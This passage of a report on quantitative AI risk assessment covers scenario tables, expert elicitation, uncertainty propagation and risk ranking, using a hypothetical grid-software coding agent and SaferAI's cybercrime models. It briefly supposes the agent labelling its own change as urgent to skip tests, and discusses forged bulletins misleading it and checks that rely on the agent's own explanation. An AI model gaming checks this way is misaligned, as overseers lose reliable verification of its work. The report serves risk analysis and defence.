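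One of the nine deletions is a mistake. An exempt change does skip the tests, but an agent that can label its own work as urgent may find that label the easiest way to avoid them. Restoring that pair brings the total back to 140. Analysts should therefore delete only impossible scenarios, keep those that merely seem unlikely, and record the reason for each deletion so that others can challenge it.

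*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) applies a version of this check when building scenarios for the future of human technology from values for the economy, politics and society. A language model wrote short arguments for and against the consistency of each pair of values, and the researchers then scored the pairs from 0 to 3 and eliminated eight of the 20. They describe leaving this decision to people as standard practice in morphological analysis.

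The surviving scenarios can expose gaps in earlier work. In 14 of the company's 140, the installer picks the wrong file. The fault tree for a lasting outage omits this route because it begins with a harmful change and then considers how it could get past the tests and the reviewer. If the installer picks a faulty early draft after the reviewer has approved the corrected version, neither check has failed. The FMEA worksheet already included this error, but nobody had added it to the tree.

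The share of scenarios does not measure probability. Installer errors appear in a tenth of them only because of how the analysts filled in the table, and splitting "outsider plants a false document" into three kinds of document would change the share without changing the risk. The table also yields only combinations of the values entered in it. It cannot represent the two correct changes that together kept a switch from closing, because every value in the origin column is some kind of fault.

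### Choosing representative scenarios

A team that wants to estimate risks in detail can study only a few scenarios, perhaps a dozen, so it has to choose ones that represent the rest. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisation SaferAI does this for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. The paper classifies scenarios by who attacks (the actor), whom they attack (the target) and how (the vector). The actors range from amateur hackers to the most capable states, and the targets are sectors such as health care and finance.

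An analyst could add further dimensions, such as the attacker's intent or the strength of the target's defences. SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), leaves these out because they largely follow from the other three. A target's defences depend on what kind of organisation it is, such as a hospital, and the intent is usually clear from the attacker and the method. Omitting a dimension that depends on the others reduces the number of combinations and loses little information.

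Murray and colleagues count 560 combinations of actor, target and vector. They remove the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and favour those that have been common in the past. They then look for scenarios among the rest that show different ways AI could help an attacker: improving the quality of attacks, increasing their number, or making new kinds possible. Cybersecurity specialists check the selection.

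These rules are stricter than the deletions in a morphological table, since they remove scenarios that could happen. Relying on history also favours familiar attacks, so Murray and colleagues include a few novel ones. If the electricity company followed their approach, it might study a criminal gang that steals a reviewer's password to demand a ransom, because such crimes are common. It might also study a novel attack that the agent makes possible, in which a hostile state forges a switch bulletin.

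The dimensions of actor, target and vector suit misuse better than accidents. When the agent misreads a specification, there is no attacker, so the analysts would need other dimensions, such as where the fault began and how it got past the checks. Murray and colleagues intend their wider method for loss of control as well as misuse, but do not claim that it works for harm that builds up through many diffuse effects, such as labour market disruption. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI scenarios are also limited in scope, since most sets cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and few follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

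All these procedures combine top-down and bottom-up reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues call their taxonomy top-down, but they derived only its upper levels from general principles about how an intelligent system interacts with the world, and filled the lower levels with known failures. Murray and colleagues likewise describe choosing scenarios top-down and using data bottom-up for each step. Even with the company's own table, someone needed a general idea of what matters in an accident before filling in the columns. A team needs some general categories to avoid looking only at what it already knows, and some knowledge of its particular system to fill those categories usefully.

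### Hazards proposed by language models

A language model can suggest hundreds of hazards in minutes, and the simplest approach is to describe the system and ask for a list. *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* explains that engineers find such lists unsatisfactory because their structure varies and reviewers struggle to trace the entries back to the description. The paper presents an alternative in which the model first expands a short description into a fuller one with a list of requirements. Engineers correct this before the model proposes any hazards, and the software supplies the model with relevant safety documents.

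In a small manufacturing case, this procedure produced a better set of hazards than an ordinary model did and took less of the experts' time than traditional workshops, but its list was less complete than that of experts working alone. In the radiotherapy study by Nair and colleagues, however, language models suggested 79 failure modes that earlier analyses had not listed. A model can miss hazards that experts would find and also suggest some that they overlooked, so it is more useful as an addition to a team than as a replacement for one.

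Language models may tend to miss hazards that arise from a combination of conditions. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested five models on 60 scenarios with readings from physical sensors. The models almost always recognised the danger when a single reading exceeded its safety limit, but consistently failed to give a precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still below its limit. The five models, which included GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, are now well behind the best, so current models may do better. The result is still a reason to check a list of scenarios for combinations of faults, because a long list of single faults can look thorough without them.

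Letting a model decide which hazards to keep could skew coverage further. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated cybersecurity risks 1.66 points lower on average than human experts. The study covered ratings, not hazard discovery, and the experts are not necessarily right. But if the electricity company kept only the hazards a model rated above some cutoff, it could discard scenarios its own specialists would have kept.

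Models also repeat themselves. After writing a scenario about a forged bulletin, a model may write others about a forged email and a forged manual. To avoid this, *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) uses a generator that is never shown its earlier scenarios. For each new one, the generator receives only the definition of a risk, a template and some examples, and it runs at a setting that makes its output more varied. It could still write the same scenario twice, so a separate stage then checks the scenarios for diversity.

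The electricity company could combine this with the taxonomy by making 45 requests, one for each pair of groups, instead of asking for one long list. The model would then have to cover unfamiliar pairs as well as the hazards that people write about most. The company should prefer a model from a different supplier than the agent's, since a model that shares the agent's misunderstanding of switches is unlikely to list it as a hazard. People should write down their own hazards before reading the model's, for the same reason that they should delay reading any prepared list.

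### When to stop

A team has no way to confirm that it has found every scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues set no minimum number, saying that the right amount of sampling depends on the aspect, the purpose of the assessment and the available information. They require assessors to record why they consider an aspect finished before moving to the next. Others can then challenge that decision, but two teams could still stop at very different points.

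The framework offers assessments of different depths, so a company can limit the work in advance. The lightest version covers a few groups of aspects. The version that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend as standard covers all the groups, gives some attention to individual aspects, and searches for interactions. More demanding versions examine every aspect separately and apply the propagation operators. A company that chooses its version before starting is less likely to stop just because the latest results are uncomfortable.

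A common-sense rule is to stop when new scenarios no longer lead to new actions. If the last 20 scenarios needed only fixes already on the company's list, another 20 from the same people will probably add little. But the team may have run out of ideas while hazards remain, so before stopping it should bring in somebody new or try another search method. For example, a team that has worked through the whole taxonomy might still learn something from an hour with a line crew. Estimating how many hazards remain unfound requires a separate calculation.

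Teams must also decide when to stop dividing a scenario into smaller steps. Murray and colleagues continue until an expert could estimate each step and they have captured every way AI might affect it. They leave a step whole if choosing its parts would introduce more error than making a single overall judgement. For instance, an experienced operator may know how often crews restore power within an hour but not how often they find the right van, key and switch. Detailed steps show more about where to intervene, but they take longer and can leave out routes that an overall estimate would include.

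With limited time, covering more scenarios means studying each one less closely. In 90 hours, the company's team could spend two hours on each of the 45 pairs of groups or 18 hours on each of five scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth because they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They accept that their analysis of each pathway may be less detailed than a specialist's, and their severity and likelihood scales are correspondingly coarse. Murray and colleagues, who study fewer scenarios more closely, describe the resulting choice of scenarios as "systematic, but potentially overwhelming".

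The electricity example supports both views. Only a broad search would turn up the forged bulletin, which nobody at the company had considered. But a broad search would probably have reduced "tests and reviewer both miss a fault" to one line. The team had to follow that one scenario in detail to learn that both checks relied on the agent's explanation, and that this tripled the expected number of lasting outages. A team could sensibly spend the first 30 hours on all 45 pairs, at 40 minutes each, and the other 60 on the few scenarios that looked most serious or least understood.

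The team should also agree on what would prompt another assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest major model updates, newly discovered ways to attack the system, and regular scheduled reviews. They also want a named person responsible for launching the next assessment.

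## Estimating likelihood and severity

The electricity company can check the probabilities in its fault tree against its own logs until the supplier replaces the model in June. The analysts will then need to estimate new probabilities before the new model has installed anything. They also need to estimate how much damage each scenario would do.

### Tests, incident records and judgement

The company could have the new model write changes for old specifications and count how many are harmful. Such tests are easy to repeat, but they measure the model only in conditions the testers chose. Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) useful mainly for showing whether a capability exists, not how likely or harmful its use would be.

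A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out everything a system can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits its cybersecurity tests to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what the best models can do.

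An uplift study is closer to real use because it compares how well people do a task with and without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) used this approach to study hacking in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Murray and colleagues note that such studies are expensive, apply only to the model tested and soon go out of date.

Incident records describe real events, but selectively. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. According to Jackson and colleagues, the usual databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI played a part, and estimates of damage vary widely between sources. As attackers use AI more routinely, it also becomes harder to find a baseline of attacks made without it. Even a detailed record may not show which features of an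 attacker affect the level of risk. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which draws on a year of investigations at the AI company Anthropic, reports findings that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication indicates the level of risk.

Analysts fill the remaining gaps with expert judgement. Few people understand both AI and the relevant field, and those few are biased like anyone else. Experts also need some test results or incidents to reason from, so their judgement is not a fully independent source. Jackson and colleagues think analysts rely heavily on experts partly to make up for the shortcomings of tests.

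### Structured expert elicitation

If a manager asks five people in a meeting for a probability, the first or most senior speaker may influence the others. Structured elicitation reduces this problem by collecting estimates separately before any discussion. SaferAI uses a version called the IDEA protocol, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The electricity company, for example, might want to know how often its reviewer will miss a harmful change that the tests have already missed.

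1. Each expert works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The expert also writes down reasons.
2. The experts meet to discuss their reasons. They may discover that one of them assumed the reviewer would read the agent's explanation first and another assumed the opposite.
3. Each expert makes a second set of estimates alone.
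4. The organisers combine the second set.

Experts in many fields give ranges that are too narrow. Organisers can reduce this by asking experts to state their own confidence in a range, instead of demanding a 90% range. They can also ask calibration questions, whose answers they already know. For example, the company might ask each expert for 80% ranges on ten facts from its logs, such as the number of changes that staff reversed last March. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about eight of the ten answers. An expert whose ranges contain only four should widen their later ranges, or the organisers can give their estimates less weight.

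Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises and brought in forecasting specialists to question their reasons. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, they also sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with a good deal of data.

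An expert who is too optimistic about one safeguard may be too optimistic about all of them. If the organisers average the experts' estimates for each step and then multiply the averages, they ignore this connection between an expert's estimates, as happened with the probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments. SaferAI instead runs the whole calculation with one expert's numbers at a time and then pools the results.

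### Severity

Analysts need a unit of damage before they can estimate severity. SaferAI uses US dollars per year for cybercrime, which makes scenarios easy to compare but reduces psychological and physical harm to a financial cost. The electricity company might count the homes that lose power, with deaths recorded separately.

Damage often has a long tail, meaning a few events are far worse than the rest. If 99 outages affect 1,000 homes each and one affects a million, the typical outage affects 1,000 homes but the average is almost 11,000. Experts tend to report the most likely value, so a calculation that uses only their best guesses will miss most of the damage.

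SaferAI handles this by fitting a curve to each expert's answers. For quantities such as damage, it uses the PERT distribution, which has a lower limit *a*, a most likely value *m* and an upper limit *b*, and whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert estimates that an outage would affect between 1,000 and 60,000 homes, most likely 2,000. The mean is 11,500 homes, nearly six times the most likely value. Even this mean can be too low if the worst outages are larger than any the expert considered. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risks with very long tails and recommend modelling the extremes separately.

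### Bands instead of point values

The PRA for AI framework requires less detail from assessors. They place each scenario in a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and in a likelihood band with defined odds. The bands are coarse, spanning orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A ten-level scale combines the two judgements. Tables of reference examples for several kinds of social damage help different assessors use the bands consistently.

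In the framework, as Murray and colleagues describe it, the suggested estimate of likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, the result is 0.0005, which falls in the band between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the true probability of misuse were 0.015, the result would be 0.00075, still in the same band. If it were 0.03, the result would be 0.0015, and the scenario would move up one band.

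Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands because estimating a precise probability requires records of many similar cases, like those insurers have. No such records exist for new hazards or rare catastrophes. An assessor may be able to defend "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000" but have no reason to choose 5 in 10,000 over 4 in 10,000. The framework also requires assessors to document their uncertainty at each step, so that others can see which judgements led to the final band.

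Bands resemble older methods that carry a lower and an upper limit through a calculation. These limits can quickly become too far apart to be useful. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, the whole sequence has a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,000. To narrow this range, analysts have to say which values within each step's range are more likely.

### Carrying uncertainty through a calculation

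For the new model, a lasting outage again requires three steps: the agent writes a harmful change, the change gets past the checks, and the reversal fails. Suppose the experts can say only that each step has a probability between 0.001 and 0.1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the true value is as likely to be between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The median for each step is 0.01, and multiplying the three medians gives 1 in a million.

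The mean is higher, because values above the median can exceed it by much more than values below can fall short of it. For one step, the mean is

(0.1 − 0.001) / ln(0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 0.0215

If the three uncertainties are unrelated, the mean probability for the whole sequence is 0.0215³, or about 10 in a million. At 10,000 changes a year, the company should expect about one lasting outage a decade on average, compared with one a century when calculated from the medians.

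Most real models are too complicated for a formula like this, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. For each step, a computer picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and sets the probability to 10^(−3 + 2u), which spreads the values as the experts described. It multiplies the three probabilities, records the result and repeats. One run might produce probabilities of 0.002, 0.05 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in a million. Another might produce 0.08, 0.03 and 0.06, which multiply to 144 in a million. The average of all the runs estimates the mean, and sorting the results shows how widely they vary. Because a few large results dominate the average, an estimate from 100 runs would typically be off by about a third. With 10,000 runs, the error would be about 3%.

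However, the uncertainties may well be related. If the new model misunderstands the grid, it might write more harmful changes, in forms that the checks were not designed to catch, and alter settings that the backup omits. In the extreme case, the three probabilities rise and fall together, and the computer uses the same *u* for every step. The mean is then about 72 in a million, although the range for each step has not changed. The safeguards may still fail independently on each change, but if the experts have underestimated one failure rate, they have underestimated the others too. This differs from common-cause failure, in which safeguards fail together on one occasion.

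Analysts can represent a partial connection with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each item's probabilities depend on the items with arrows pointing to it. The company could draw arrows from "how well the new model understands the grid" to each of the three steps. Suppose good and poor understanding are equally likely. If understanding is good, each step's probability is between 0.001 and 0.01, and if it is poor, between 0.01 and 0.1, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each step on its own has the same range as before, but the mean probability of the whole sequence is about 30 in a million.

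| Probability of a lasting outage, per million changes | Unrelated uncertainties | Linked by the model's understanding | Moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 10 | 30 | 72 |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.02 to 46 | 0.007 to 143 | 0.002 to 501 |
| Chance that it exceeds 100 | 2% | 8% | 17% |

A Bayesian network also shows how evidence about one step should change the estimates for the others. Suppose the company gives the new model a single trial change to write, and that change would have caused an outage. This is ten times as likely if the model's understanding is poor, so the probability of poor understanding rises from 50% to 91%. The estimates for the checks and the reversal procedure each rise from 2.1% to 3.6%, although nobody has tested either of them. The mean for the whole sequence rises from 30 to 76 in a million.

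### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

SaferAI has used these techniques in nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. The team used past incidents and other published data to estimate these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, and then asked how AI would change them.

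They used two benchmarks as evidence of what an AI model can do. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software vulnerabilities. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each factor in a risk model, the experts considered an AI whose limit was one of the chosen tasks, meaning it could solve that task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten. They then estimated the factor's value if attackers had full access to that AI. The five estimates give five points on a curve that relates benchmark performance to the factor, such as the probability that an attack succeeds. In the Bayesian network, the benchmark score is a shared cause that affects many estimates, like the new model's understanding of the grid.

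This takes a lot of work. With ten factors and five levels of ability, an expert has to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and then revise them. To save time, the team did not ask about AI's effect on probabilities that were already at least 85% without it. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Their estimates covered only one of the nine models, which was about ransomware attacks against small companies.

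For the other eight, SaferAI used five simulated experts, copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different professional backgrounds in their instructions. One human specialist checked their estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by no more than 15%, and by less than 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences accumulated, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

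The human estimates also had weaknesses. Experts who disagree with the rest of a group have reason to give wider ranges, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that some did this much more than others. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was only a third of the baseline figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for every level of ability.

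SaferAI calculated the risk at two levels of AI ability: the best benchmark scores as of October 2025, which newer AI models have since exceeded, and reliable success on every task. At the 2025 level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine risk models, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. Total risk was significantly greater at the higher level. AI increased both the number of attacks and their chance of success, and no single factor drove the increase across all the risk models. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

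Expected damage fell in the two exceptions, espionage by capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall probably came from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which removed the long upper tail and lowered the mean. Similarly, in the electricity example, replacing the range of 0.001 to 0.1 with a narrow range around 0.01 would lower the mean for that step by about half, even without any evidence that the step was safer.

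The models also assume that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods, which may make the estimates too high. They omit the likelihood that easier crimes attract more criminals and may miss rare, extreme losses, which may make the estimates too low. Since eight of the nine models depend on a language model's judgement, their results are better evidence that the method can work than of how much AI increases cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

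### Bayesian networks for risk thresholds

A government needs more than a model of expected damage to decide when to intervene. Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with Jackson's earlier proposal, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Murray co-wrote the comparison, so people behind both approaches contributed to it.

Both approaches use Bayesian networks, but for different purposes. SaferAI follows particular kinds of attack step by step and estimates the damage. Jackson's proposal would represent the wider system, including defences, and estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat has crossed a threshold. Crossing it could trigger a mandatory audit or a pause in releasing a model. Aviation already has numerical thresholds of this kind. American regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to be rarer than one in a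 billion flight hours.

Suppose the electricity company will adopt the new model only if it is at least 95% sure that lasting outages would occur less than once a year (100 per million changes). If the uncertainties are unrelated, the company is 98% sure and can go ahead. If the model's understanding of the grid links them, the company is only 92% sure, and if they move together, it is 83% sure. The experts' range for each step is the same in all three cases, so the decision depends on how the estimates are connected.

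Adding the wider system makes a network harder to complete. An item with three yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for eight combinations, and one with ten causes needs them for 1,024. Like fault trees, standard Bayesian networks cannot contain feedback loops. Jackson acknowledges these limits and the difficulty of getting reliable estimates from experts when there are few past cases.

Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models, because different decisions need different kinds of evidence. A threshold needs a cautious upper estimate of risk. A set of scenarios like SaferAI's may work more as a lower estimate, since it leaves out the risk from scenarios nobody modelled. It can still help a company decide which safeguard to improve. If two models give different estimates of the damage but both show that better tests would reduce it more than a second reviewer would, the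 company can choose better tests on that basis.

### The objection of false precision

Critics say that such numbers look more reliable than they are. Carlucci and colleagues declined to estimate any from public documents for this reason. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper doubted that the available data justified more complex models, because added detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make the result highly sensitive to poorly supported assumptions.

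Defenders of numerical estimates reply that verbal ones are no safer, because analysts who write that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime can claim to have been right after almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the records show no change, the model clearly needs a review. Using numbers can also reveal disagreement, as when two experts who both call a risk "moderate" discover that one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000.

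This reply is strongest for ordinary cybercrime, where new data arrive every year, although AI and defences change at the same time, which makes it hard to tell why cybercrime rose or fell. It is weaker for catastrophes that have never happened, because the estimate is needed before such an event could test it. Analysts can still test parts of a model, for example by comparing one step with an uplift study, or vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend such checks but acknowledge that a model can pass them and still misrepresent the real risk.

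Giving a range instead of a single number does not fully answer the objection either. In the electricity example, the same three ranges gave means of 10, 30 and 72 in a million, depending on an assumption the experts may never have discussed. Coarse bands have the same problem, since 10 and 72 can fall in different bands. The company should report all three results with the assumption behind each. It should then give the new model more trial changes to find out how well it understands the grid, because the answer would affect every other estimate.

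## Ranking the scenarios

The electricity company's analysts now have more scenarios than the staff can handle at once, so they need to decide which to address first. Different ranking rules can put the same scenarios in different orders, and some popular rules can place a small risk ahead of a large one.

### Risk priority numbers

Many FMEA teams multiply three scores, each from 1 to 10, to get a risk priority number (RPN). Suppose the company's team scores two failure modes: a harmful change to the switch software, and a log message too vague to help trace a fault.

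| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful change | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Vague log message | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |

If the team works down from the highest number, it will rewrite the log message before it deals with a fault that could black out 40,000 homes. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, has a starker example from manufacturing. A failure mode that can kill a customer scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection. One that causes only minor annoyance scores 3, 8 and 10, so both have an RPN of 240.

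Multiplying these scores is a mistake because they are ordinal, which means they show order but not distance. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. As Quality Digest explains, even adding scores makes sense only if the steps between them are equal. Suppose the company replaced every severity score with its square. The failure modes would stay in the same order of severity, but the harmful change would now get 81 × 2 × 4 = 648 and the log message 9 × 6 × 5 = 270. This reverses their original ranking, which therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of labels.

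*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed" and lists further problems. The scale has gaps, since multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 gives only 120 different results, with none between 900 and 1,000. Very different failure modes can have the same RPN, as 24 combinations of scores give 72, including a severity of 1 with an occurrence of 8 and a detection score of 9. A one-point increase can also have a different effect depending on which score it changes. One more point of severity would add 8 to the harmful change's RPN, but one more point of occurrence would add 36 and lift it above the log message.

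The car industry has since dropped the RPN. AIAG (2019), an American industry group, announced a handbook written with its German counterpart, the VDA. The handbook replaces the number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low (VDA QMC, 2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced the method. Teams find the priority by looking up their three scores in a table, which Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)* reproduces in full. Severity matters most, then occurrence, then detection. For a high priority, the team must recommend an action or document why the existing controls are acceptable.

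The new table gives both of the company's failure modes a low priority. The older practice was stricter here, since it required attention to any severity of 9 or 10 whatever the RPN. The harmful change would rise to medium priority with a detection score of 5 and to high with a score of 7, while the log message would stay low however hard it was to detect. The team gave the harmful change a detection score of 4 because it assumed that the tests and the reviewer were separate checks. Both rely on the agent's explanation, so 7 may be more accurate, and the harmful change would then need action.

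### Risk matrices

A risk matrix has bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, with a rating in each cell. The UK's 2025 National Risk Register, as Touzet and colleagues describe it, uses one to compare threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks. The PRA for AI framework uses a matrix to convert its bands into risk levels from 0 to 9. The part of that matrix below shows each level and, in brackets, the expected number of deaths at the lower limits of both bands.

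| Likelihood, at least | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths | 500 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 (70) | 8 (4,000) | 9 (350,000) | 9 (50 million) |
| 1 in 100 | 6 (7) | 7 (400) | 8 (35,000) | 9 (5 million) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 (0.7) | 6 (40) | 7 (3,500) | 8 (500,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 (0.07) | 5 (4) | 6 (350) | 8 (50,000) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 (0.007) | 4 (0.4) | 6 (35) | 7 (5,000) |

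A scenario can get a higher level than another despite having fewer expected deaths. A 1-in-10 chance of 40,000 deaths gets level 8, with 4,000 expected deaths, while a 1-in-100,000 chance of 500 million deaths gets level 7, with 5,000. The mismatch can be larger, as when a 1-in-10 chance of 700 deaths gets level 7, with 70 expected deaths, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths gets level 6, with 350.

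In these examples the matrix ranks the likelier risk higher, but in other cases it ranks the more severe one higher. For example, a 1-in-10-million chance of 3.5 million deaths (0.35 expected deaths) gets level 5, which is above the level 4 given to a 1-in-100,000 chance of 40,000 deaths (0.4 expected deaths).

All these figures use the lower limits, but each cell covers a wide range. The cell for a likelihood of at least 1 in 10 and at least 40,000 deaths runs from 4,000 to almost 3.5 million expected deaths. An assessor who knows only which cells two risks fall in often cannot tell which risk is larger.

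Wide bands can also hide a large change in risk. Suppose a lasting outage would cause about $10 million in damage, which puts it in the lowest severity band. Its yearly probability is 1.5% with independent checks and 4.5% with the shared explanation, but both give level 4, as would a probability of 50%. The framework is meant for harm to society, so the company would need a matrix with narrower bands for its own decisions.

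*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such problems are general. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can place a smaller risk above a larger one, and different users can give the same risk opposite ratings. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that the basic result assumes likelihood and impact are independent and evenly spread. Errors become more common when likelier events are less harmful, as is often the case with outages.

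This problem can be serious in a matrix with only two bands for likelihood and two for outage size. Suppose the company calls a yearly likelihood "high" above 50% and an outage "large" above 50,000 homes. It rates a scenario as medium risk if only one of these applies and as low risk if neither does.

| Scenario | Yearly likelihood | Homes affected | Rating | Expected homes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
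| Frequent small outage | 60% | 15,000 | Medium | 9,000 |
| Occasional outage | 35% | 40,000 | Low | 14,000 |
| Rare large outage | 15% | 60,000 | Medium | 9,000 |

The scenario with the largest risk gets the lowest rating. The three scenarios lie on a straight line, with 10,000 fewer homes for each extra 10 percentage points of likelihood. If all the company's scenarios lay on that line, the ratings would put every pair of low-rated and medium-rated scenarios in the wrong order, and the analysts would do better to choose between them at random.

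### Using a matrix to sort

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues that risk matrices have become so common that everyone uses them without question. They are simple, their traffic-light colours are easy to read, and they seem suitable when data are scarce. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying mainly on qualitative rankings, even in a crisis, because they can hide differences of several orders of magnitude.

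Talbot (2018) defends matrices as a quick way to get results from a workshop and present them. Talbot accepts most of Cox's findings but thinks they apply more narrowly than many readers suppose. Talbot argues that testing a poorly defined matrix in isolation from its inputs does not reflect real-world results, just as a laboratory can establish the lethal dose of a drug without learning how people use it. Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements built into them.

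Koessler and Schuett gave matrices their strongest grade of recommendation, partly because a company can use one to compare catastrophes with ordinary financial risks. They suggest giving severity more weight than likelihood when a catastrophe's likelihood is highly uncertain. They also suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability, which depends mainly on how good the existing controls are. The company could then rate the forged bulletin by how easily such a bulletin could reach the agent, without estimating how often anyone would send one.

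Cox's results are less damaging if the matrix only sorts scenarios into groups for further work. If a small risk lands in the top group, the analysts lose some time before they find the mistake. A large risk in the bottom group is more dangerous because nobody will study it again. The company should therefore recheck scenarios near a boundary and a random sample from the bottom group.

### Reporting the highest level

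An assessment may contain hundreds of scenarios, and decision-makers usually want a summary. The PRA for AI workbook reports the highest level that any scenario reached, both for each group of aspects and for the whole assessment. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule so that lower risks would not dilute the most serious findings. If an assessment has one scenario at level 8 and nine at level 2, the average is 2.6. Adding ten more scenarios at level 2 would lower the average to 2.3, even though no risk had decreased.

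The same caution applies to disagreements within a team. Assessors first compare their reasons, and if they still disagree, they use the highest estimate. This reduces the chance of underestimating a risk, but the highest of ten estimates is also more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

The highest level does not show how many scenarios reached it. One system might have a single scenario at level 7 and another might have 50, so the workbook also counts the scenarios in every cell of the matrix. Splitting a scenario can lower its level because, as Koessler and Schuett warn, a more detailed description produces more risks, each with a lower rating. For example, a lasting outage with a yearly probability of 1.5% gets level 4. If the team split it into three causes with a probability of 0.5% each, every cause would get level 3, and so would the summary. Analysts should therefore combine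 the causes of the same outcome before they look up its level.

### Expected loss and exceedance curves

Analysts with estimates of frequency and damage can rank scenarios by expected loss, the product of the two. The figures below are invented and are for a case in which the tests and the reviewer share the agent's explanation. A home-hour is one home without power for one hour.

| Scenario | Times per year | Home-hours lost each time | Expected home-hours per year |
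|---|---|---|---|
| Forged bulletin affects every substation | 0.002 | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Lasting outage | 0.045 | 400,000 | 18,000 |
| Brief outage | 0.85 | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| Vague log message delays a repair | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

Unlike RPNs, these products are measured in a real unit, home-hours a year, so analysts can add them. They total 47,500. The log message now ranks last, and the forged bulletin ranks first by a narrow margin.

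Expected loss hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare large ones, which is why Kaplan and Garrick preferred an exceedance curve. The curve is especially useful for comparing safeguards. Suppose the company can afford only one of two projects. It could keep the agent's explanation from the reviewer, which would make the checks independent, or it could verify the source of every manufacturer's bulletin, which would make a successful forgery ten times rarer.

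| Times per year that a loss reaches | Now | Independent checks | Verified bulletins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 home-hours | 0.897 | 0.297 | 0.895 |
| 400,000 home-hours | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.045 |
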